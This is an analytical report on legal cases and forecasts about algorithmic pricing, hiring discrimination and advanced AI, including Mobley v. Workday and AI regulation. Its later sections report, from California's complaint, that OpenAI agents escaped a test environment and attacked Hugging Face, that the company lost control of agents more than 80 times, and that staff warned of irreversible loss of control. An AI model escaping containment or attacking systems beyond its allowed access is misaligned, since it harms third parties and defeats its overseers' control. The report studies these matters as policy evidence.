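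Workday replied that it made no recommendations. Lin pointed to its website, which advertised AI-driven job recommendations, and to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares a CV with a job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected. Lin answered that being accused of harming too many people does not excuse a company from notifying them.

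She also ruled in March 2026 that federal age law lets job applicants, not only employees, sue over disparate impact. According to HR Dive, Workday had argued that Congress tried and failed to add applicants to the law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought commentators had made too much of the order and summed it up as "not much, carry on". But the order did keep the age claim alive, and two appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read the same law the opposite way. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Ninth Circuit could still side with those courts later, which would defeat the age claims of all 15,000 people who have joined.

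Workday argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the law's reach depended on where Workday acted, and the plaintiffs alleged that it designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 decision of the state's highest court, under which an agent is liable for its own conduct even if nobody has shown that the employer broke the law. A vendor based in California may therefore face claims under that state's law from applicants anywhere in the country.

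Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out ill and disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

### What the applicants still have to prove

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The applicants have to show that it scored them, that the scores put protected groups at a disadvantage, and that they lost a fair chance at jobs as a result. Workday can then defend itself by justifying the scoring criteria.

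Workday's latest filings, of 10 November 2026, dispute each of the first three points. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It says two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to switch them on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not record it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

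Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, a rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against relying on personal stories, but it does not show that the software is harmless. Suppose an older applicant would get an interview for 5 per cent of her applications without the software and 4 per cent with it. Over 100 applications she would lose one interview on average, which she could not detect. Over ten million applications, people like her would lose 100,000 interviews. Detecting that one-point difference would require the employers' records.

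The plaintiffs have struggled to get those records. In May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce the diversity reports on its own staff that it files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

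Maatman and colleagues, whose firm represents employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay private. If many companies follow that advice, applicants will not see the best evidence about hiring software. Kleinberg and colleagues were optimistic on the condition that the law required disclosure. Workday's example supports that condition, because the company can point to its tests in public while withholding the results in court.

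The plaintiffs' lawyers are another weakness in the case. In January 2026 Lin said there was evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported. She is due to hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the race, sex, age and disability claims can go ahead as class actions and whether to break up the age collective. If Workday wins both points, thousands of people would have to sue individually, and few would find that worthwhile.

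### Did disparate impact law fail as predicted?

Barocas and Selbst called disparate impact law the best hope for victims of data mining, but expected it to fail against accurate proxies. They were right about the first point, since the Workday plaintiffs have only their disparate impact claims left after Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

No court has tested the second half, because none of the American cases has reached the point where a judge weighs a program's accuracy against its effect on a protected group. The Earnest case came closest. A college's average default rate probably helps predict whether its graduates will repay, but Earnest settled, so no court had to decide whether that justified using it. The Workday plaintiffs' claim about career gaps could raise the same question. Workday will have an easier defence on the age claims than on the race or sex claims,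 since federal age law accepts any reasonable factor other than age.

It is therefore still unclear whether Barocas and Selbst were right about accurate proxies. So far plaintiffs have struggled with the earlier questions of who counts as the employer and who holds the data. Barocas and Selbst did foresee something like the data problem, warning that the source of unintended discrimination could be unusually hard to identify or to explain to a court. After almost four years, the Workday plaintiffs have not shown that the software caused their rejections.

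### Rules written for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first American law to require audits of hiring software. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor calculate how often the software selects people of each sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and warn applicants before using the software. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

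For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Employers can decide for themselves that their software does neither, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are right. A state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the rules. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

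Even full compliance would have left gaps, because the law does not cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday case, and does not require a tool to pass any threshold. Sellers also cites Stanford research showing that a tool can pass an audit overall and still screen out black applicants.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate as a share of white rate |
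|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120% |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50% |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 85% |

The combined figure is above the four-fifths mark, although black applicants for job B are selected at half the white rate.

In 2024 Colorado went further, passing a law that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in jobs, loans, housing and other important decisions. Businesses objected to the cost. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time to rewrite the law, then narrowed it. By December 2026 it had no enforcement record.

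Other states have changed ordinary discrimination law instead. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. The postcode rule addresses the case of the warehouse that hires by distance. California has required employers since October 2025 to keep the data from automated hiring systems for four years, which is part of what Kleinberg and his co-authors asked for. Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence.

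Barocas and Selbst have since become more doubtful about audits, at least for the newest software. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), Wang, Barocas, Selbst and a fourth researcher point out that an auditor can check a program built for one task by comparing its output with a known right answer. A general language model has no such task, and its behaviour changes with the instructions an employer gives it. The researchers recommend relying less on rules about the technology and more on regulating what companies use AI for and what results from it. If an employer gives CVs to a chatbot, for example, an audit of the chatbot would reveal little about how it treats that firm's applicants.

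### European rules on high-risk software and credit scores

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes hiring and credit-scoring software as "high-risk". Companies that supply it must check their training data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the results. The Act also lets them process data on race or health, under strict conditions, to look for bias. That would help with the problem the Workday plaintiffs ran into, because testing software for age bias requires knowing people's ages. The suppliers' duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready.

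The EU's Court of Justice has meanwhile made more use of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Lin reached a similar result for Workday seven months later, on different legal grounds.

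In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the check had used her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a judge or regulator, who decides how much she may see. In the Workday case, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to ask for the data, and their request failed.

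Both rulings make it easier for a rejected person to learn that a score played a part and to find out why, though neither concerned discrimination.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told US agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases and to remove the doctrine from federal policy as far as the law allowed. Bloomberg Government reported that the EEOC had by then deleted its guidance on AI. The agency later told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to drop the doctrine from its lending rules. Another order, in December 2025, criticised Colorado's AI law by name and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

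Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. Lin's 2026 rulings show that judges still hear these claims. States can act too, as Massachusetts did against Earnest less than three months after the order. But the federal agency has retreated from these cases, and it could demand an employer's records without first persuading a judge that it had a plausible case. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the result as a fractured legal landscape. Because fewer people are looking for discrimination, the enforcement record after April 2025 is also a worse guide to how much of it there is.

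In August 2019, five months after it charged Facebook with housing discrimination, the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have shielded many landlords and lenders from disparate impact claims if they relied on an outside company's algorithm. The final version in 2020 dropped the passage on algorithms but still made such claims harder to win, and a judge blocked it before it took effect.

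None of the forecasts from 2016 to 2020 examined earlier allowed for enforcers abandoning disparate impact law. Warners and sceptics disagreed about whether the law was adequate, but both assumed the government would keep enforcing it. The optimism of Kleinberg and his co-authors depended on regulation, so the retreat from enforcement removes a condition of their forecast but does not refute it. Barocas and Selbst came closest when they wrote that reform would expose a conflict between two ideas of what discrimination law is for, one that forbids sorting people by race at all and one that tries to end the disadvantage of particular groups. The 2025 order reflects the first idea. But Barocas and Selbst raised the conflict as an obstacle to strengthening the law and did not predict that a government would use it to weaken existing law.

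## Patterns of error, and what they imply for forecasts about advanced AI

Both sides got some things right, partly because they were often answering different questions. The table gives one typical prediction from each side for each area and kind of claim, with the verdict as of December 2026. The words in brackets show whether the forecaster made a flat statement, called the outcome likely, or only said that it may happen. In the row on the law, the warners predicted that existing law would miss the harm, and the sceptics predicted that it would be adequate.

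| Kind of claim | Pricing software | Platforms | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is possible | Warners: borne out (may). Sceptics: not borne out (flat) | Warners: borne out (flat). Sceptics: borne out (flat) | Warners: borne out (flat). Sceptics: partly borne out (may) |
| It is common | Warners: partly borne out (likely). Sceptics: undecided | Warners: partly borne out (flat). Sceptics: not borne out (may) | Warners: borne out (likely). Sceptics: no forecast |
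| It does much harm | Both undecided | Warners: undecided. Sceptics: no forecast | Warners: borne out (flat). Sceptics: no forecast |
| The law will miss it, or cope | Warners: partly borne out (may). Sceptics: partly borne out (likely) | Warners: borne out (flat). Sceptics: partly borne out (flat) | Warners: not borne out (flat). Sceptics: undecided |
| Governments will act | Warners: partly borne out (may). Sceptics: partly borne out (flat) | No forecast from either side | No forecast from either side |

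Several of these verdicts are debatable. The first cell counts the sceptics as wrong because, in Klein's summary, they claimed that the kinds of collusion the law might miss were "still science fiction". Programs had colluded in the laboratory by 2020, which is enough to refute a claim about what was possible. The laboratory results don't establish what happens in real markets, so Schwalbe's judgement that the problem was not yet relevant remains undecided.

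Khan's unqualified forecast that a few firms would dominate platform markets counts as only a partial hit, because TikTok succeeded in social media. Her forecast about the law counts as a full hit, but it covers a narrow point, that a predatory pricing suit against a platform would be almost impossible to win. Enforcers beat Google on other grounds, so Ohlhausen's forecast about the law also counts as a hit.

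Eubanks correctly predicted harm from discrimination against poor people, as the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals showed. The mathbabe blog was wrong about discrimination law when it said that "our laws are not equipped". Barocas and Selbst made a more careful claim about accurate proxies, but no court has tested it.

### Which side forecast better?

The verdicts can be converted to Brier scores by counting a claim that came true as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5 and a wrong one as 0, and leaving out undecided claims. This method assigns a probability of 90 per cent to unhedged claims and 80 per cent to claims that use "likely", and scores claims that use "may" twice, at 30 and at 70 per cent. An unhedged claim then adds 0.01 to its side's total if it came true and 0.81 if it was wrong.

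| Claims scored | "May" means 30% | "May" means 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Warners, 11 decided claims | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Sceptics, 7 decided claims | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Warners without "our laws are not equipped" | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Sceptics without "still science fiction" | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The warners score better whether "may" is read as 30 or 70 per cent. But the ranking is fragile, because each side's score depends heavily on one confident mistake. Excluding only the sceptics' mistake puts the sceptics ahead at 30 per cent. If both mistakes are excluded, the sides tie at 30 per cent and the warners lead at 70.

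There are good reasons to leave out both the blog post, which dates from 2014, before the main debate began, and the science fiction line, which is an opponent's summary. The sceptics also did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.11 on their claims. The same forecast would have scored 0.16 on the warners' claims, and at the lower reading of "may" the warners only matched it.

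The warners and sceptics are mostly the people whom later writers quoted, and the record of older AI forecasts is similarly selective. When Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous predictions back to their sources, he found that people had often exaggerated them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky denied having made the best-known prediction attributed to him, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. About 70 per cent of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from three groups of people, one of which was made up of those whom a single interviewer had chosen to ask.

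### Which patterns hold

In pricing, collusion organised by people came well before collusion by programs acting alone. Enforcers brought cases against the poster sellers and landlords who used RealPage, but nobody has yet proved that separate programs taught themselves to collude in a real market. The enforcement record exaggerates this gap because people who agree to fix prices leave messages that investigators can find.

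The "people first" pattern applies to collusion but not to discrimination. Amazon's recruiting tool had learned to mark down women's applications before its team disbanded in early 2017, years before the EEOC sued iTutorGroup over age limits that a person had set. A program can learn bias from old records alone, but to collude it needs a rival that responds to it. The pattern should therefore not be generalized to all algorithms.

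A second common impression is that legal outcomes took five to ten years. The dates show a wider spread.

| Case | Began | Position in December 2026 | Time taken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup's age limits | 2022 | Settled in 2023 | About 1 year |
| Facebook's housing adverts | March 2019 | Settled in 2022 | About 3 years |
| Renters against RealPage | Late 2022 | Court approved the settlements in autumn 2026 | About 4 years |
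| Workday's hiring software | February 2023 | Undecided | Nearly 4 years |
| FTC against Meta | December 2020 | Meta won in 2025, appeal pending | 6 years |
| US government against Google over search | October 2020 | Google lost in 2024, appeals pending | 6 years |
| European Commission against Google over shopping results | 2010 | Google lost its last appeal in 2024 | 14 years |

Companies that settled were finished within about four years, while those that fought took six years or more, and two of the three long cases are still open. Even a settlement may not end the matter. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states told a federal court that RealPage's deal with the Justice Department did not resolve their claims. In the District of Columbia's suit, which began in 2023, a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360's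 *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The pattern holds if it is limited to contested cases and the lower end is raised to about six years.

Cases repeatedly ended in settlement, usually with a payment or a promise to change and no admission of wrongdoing. Courts were readier to find liability than to impose strong remedies in the two government cases against Google, but in few others, so this should not be counted as a general pattern. Meta won on liability. No judge has found after a trial that competitors colluded through a pricing program, and the only two rulings that software had discriminated came from Finland and Italy.

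Political reversals belong on the list. The row on governments is the emptiest in the table. None of the table's forecasts allowed for the federal government abandoning disparate impact cases in 2025, or for California making it easier to sue over shared pricing software in 2026. Nor did any of them predict that Lina Khan, who wrote *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* as a student, would be running the FTC when it sued Amazon.

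Hardly anyone predicted how large the harms would be, so we can't conclude that forecasters were worst at predicting size. Researchers have since measured a few effects, such as the higher margins at German petrol stations, but there was no forecast to compare them with.

### Language models and agents

The debate of 2016 to 2020 was about software built for a single task, such as setting a price or ranking applicants. Large language models can do these tasks and many others, and almost nobody planned for them. Ezrachi and Stucke came closest when they wrote that better technology might eventually let self-learning programs collude, and language models have since done so in laboratory experiments. Hardly anyone expected hiring models that favour women or black applicants, or chatbots that compete with Google's search engine.

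Lawmakers also based their rules on the older kind of software. Wang and Barocas point out that one set of rules can cover both hiring scores and credit scores, because they raise the same worries about fairness and explanation. A language model may write a children's story, a contract or a piece of code, which raise worries that have little in common. Lawmakers who want to regulate the model itself are left with properties they can measure, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and Barocas call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

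Neither side thought much about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by browsing websites or running code. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The closest anyone came to anticipating this in the earlier debate was Vestager's principle that a company cannot hide behind a computer program.

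### Present forecasts about advanced AI

Some forecasters now give dates and numbers. The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

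Experts and superforecasters both gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16 per cent by that date. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The order was reversed in pricing, where people's own schemes came first.

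The same experts considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. They put its chance by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. They also forecast the size of a harm, which hardly anyone did before 2020. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

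Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports another survey, from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk only as far as 2030. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, at 21.5 per cent if companies carry on as they are. With cost-effective precautions, the estimate drops to 12 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale.

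The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The second set a far higher death-toll threshold and a slightly earlier deadline, yet its experts gave one of the 24 risks a higher probability than the first survey's experts gave to any major event at all. They also rated 18 of the risks at 10 per cent or more. If those 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower. The second survey also counted "intangible" damage, which may account for much of the difference. But this makes the survey harder to score, since people could argue in 2030 over whether such damage had happened.

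A third kind of forecast concerns the law and closely follows the sceptics' reasoning. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the general rules on harm, contract and crime are as ready for AI as they were for earlier inventions. He cites Ohlhausen on the need for regulators to be humble, and uses the history of the elevator as a warning. Early laws set a minimum age for operators of fast elevators, and Minnesota required operators to have a licence, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

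Dickinson's best example is defamation. ChatGPT wrongly stated that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required that a defendant write the words personally, so a court can ask whether the company designed its product carelessly or kept publishing the falsehood after learning of it. Dickinson expects the rules on defective products and careless drivers to cover most cases involving self-driving cars.

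Dickinson concedes that opaque software strains these rules. If a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, nobody may be able to tell whether the code, the training data or a clash between systems was to blame. He suggests that the law could either leave the loss with the victim, as it does whenever nobody can prove fault, or make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. This makes the forecast hard to test, because if the law counts as coping whether or not victims are paid, no outcome could prove him wrong.

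In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to make AI companies pay regardless of fault. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence, even though the standards for careful AI development are still forming. Anat Lior of Drexel University replies that when a car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without looking inside the car's software.

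Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars think existing liability rules are inadequate because AI is opaque and unpredictable, and considers them mistaken in seeing AI as uniquely disruptive. *Acting with AI* (2026) is closer to the scholars' view. It describes cases in which the user did not choose the harmful steps and the developer did not foresee them. It proposes treating the log of exchanges between person and machine as the main evidence of where things went wrong, which helps only if someone keeps the log and hands it over.

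### California's suit as a test

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The state relied on its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither written for AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

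California's complaint blames people's decisions, so the state does not have to explain why the agents did what they did, which is the difficulty that troubles Dickinson. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Antitrust enforcers also did best when they could point to something people had done, such as sharing data or signing an exclusive contract.

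So far the suit supports only the claim that existing law gives an enforcer a way to start a case. A court still has to decide whether careless testing is a public nuisance, and what to order if it is. If the case moves at the speed of the government's search case against Google, the court will rule on liability in about September 2030.

California has also had trouble getting evidence, the obstacle that has slowed the Workday plaintiffs. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, although the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A private plaintiff, who has no subpoena power before suing, would have even less evidence.

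The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People are still phrasing forecasts this way ten years after the debate on pricing software began.

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | What makes it hard to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | End of 2050 | Deciding whether AI caused the event |
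| Axios, on the 272 experts: catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 21.5%, or 12% with precautions | 2030 | Intangible damage counts |
| Dickinson: existing general law is ready for AI | None given | None given | Compensation and no compensation both fit |
| OpenAI employees: irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "Very near term" | No number and no date |

### Which lessons carry over

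The advice to separate kinds of claim also applies to forecasts about advanced AI. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious damage without being told to, but not how often they will, just as the Q-learning experiments did not show how many shops had colluding software. The attack should affect a forecast of mass deaths even less than a forecast of how often agents will do such damage.

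A forecast about the law needs to specify a date and which stage of the legal response it predicts. "The law will cope" was true of Google if it meant that a court would find the company liable, but it has not come true if it meant that competition would return. For AI agents, the same words could mean that somebody sues, that somebody wins, that the victims get their money or that companies become more careful. California has sued over agents, but chatbots have drawn more suits. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT on a single day in October 2026, and their complaints shared large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

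Politics is as hard to forecast as before. The experts and superforecasters in the 2026 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecasters had expected governments to act, but the survey question covered a different kind of action. Similarly, the OECD had expected a rethink of what counts as an agreement, whereas California changed the rules for starting a lawsuit.

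Dickinson's forecast is less vulnerable to changes in government enforcement than the one by Kleinberg and his co-authors. Theirs depended on regulators demanding records, while Dickinson's depends on courts, where private parties can sue. Mobley's private suit against Workday continued after the federal government stopped pursuing disparate impact cases.

The pattern that is least safe to apply to advanced AI is that harm from people's schemes comes before harm that systems cause on their own. It held for pricing because a pricing program could cause harm on its own only if a rival responded to its prices, whereas an AI agent needs only a goal and access to the internet.

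### Why the comparison may mislead

Pricing errors and biased scores happen thousands of times, so researchers can count them. A catastrophe may happen once or never, and until it does there are no cases, fines or datasets to study. Brier scores hardly help to judge forecasts of such an event. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. Both are much better than the warners' 0.12, though one forecaster's estimate was ten times the other's. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, conclude that estimating the probability of such a disaster is not meaningful, since there are no past data to check it against.

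A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, the chance of nine successful flights in a row would have been 39 per cent.

Advanced AI also changes faster than the earlier software did. The software that landlords used was much the same when the renters settled as when they sued. By the time a judge rules on California's suit, OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times, and the complaint already describes the models in development as drastically more advanced than those on sale. The 2026 panel's optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

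These objections apply most strongly to the argument that advanced AI will be fine because earlier warnings about algorithms were only half right. Past pricing cases are weak evidence about the odds of an unprecedented disaster, but they remain good evidence about institutions. Slow courts are a bigger problem when the technology moves faster, and damages are limited because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

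### Should governments wait for evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that evidence on the risks emerges slowly while AI rapidly becomes more capable.

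The dispute sharpened in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to assess whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Members of Congress from California objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued in an article that year that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

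Casper and colleagues answered that this standard guarantees delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s also asked for more research. Companies choose what to publish, and their lawyers routinely advise them not to write down dangers that a court might see. Five of the seventeen researchers also had company ties that the article did not disclose, though it later added a general note that some affiliations were missing.

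Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which limit how the developer does it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each.

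The two camps have since moved closer. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study whose lead writers included Bommasani. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count prediction and historical comparison as evidence, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They recommend transparency, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers.

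Who supplies the evidence remains in dispute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that two American administrations with opposite views on regulation both told agencies to base policy on evidence. The paper studies what outsiders submit when agencies ask for comments, and separates "issue advocates", who bring evidence for a policy they already favour, from "honest brokers", who widen the range of options.

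The record of 2016 to 2020 mostly favours early process rules. The best real-world evidence on pricing software exists because Germany made petrol stations report every price change. Where no rule required disclosure, the evidence stayed hidden, and Workday can still withhold its bias tests. Waiting for evidence of harm before making rules can also become circular. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at Stanford, called rules against AI discrimination a "solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist". Federal agencies have since stopped looking for much of that discrimination, so less evidence of it will turn up.

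Process rules can do more harm than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call the downside "practically negligible". Chilean petrol stations' margins rose after they had to publish their prices, and New York City's audit law, which let employers decide whether it covered them, produced few published audits. A reporting rule for AI incidents would need somebody other than the company to decide what counts as an incident, and a way to keep details of successful attacks from people who might copy them.

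The record gives more support to those who would wait before making substantive rules. Colorado's lawmakers narrowed their law on AI discrimination before it had been used in any case, and audits designed for software that does one job fit language models badly. Such mistakes can be corrected, and so can some harms, such as an overcharge on rent. But a government that expects an irreversible harm has a reason to limit what developers do before the evidence is complete, even if some of the rules turn out to be bad.
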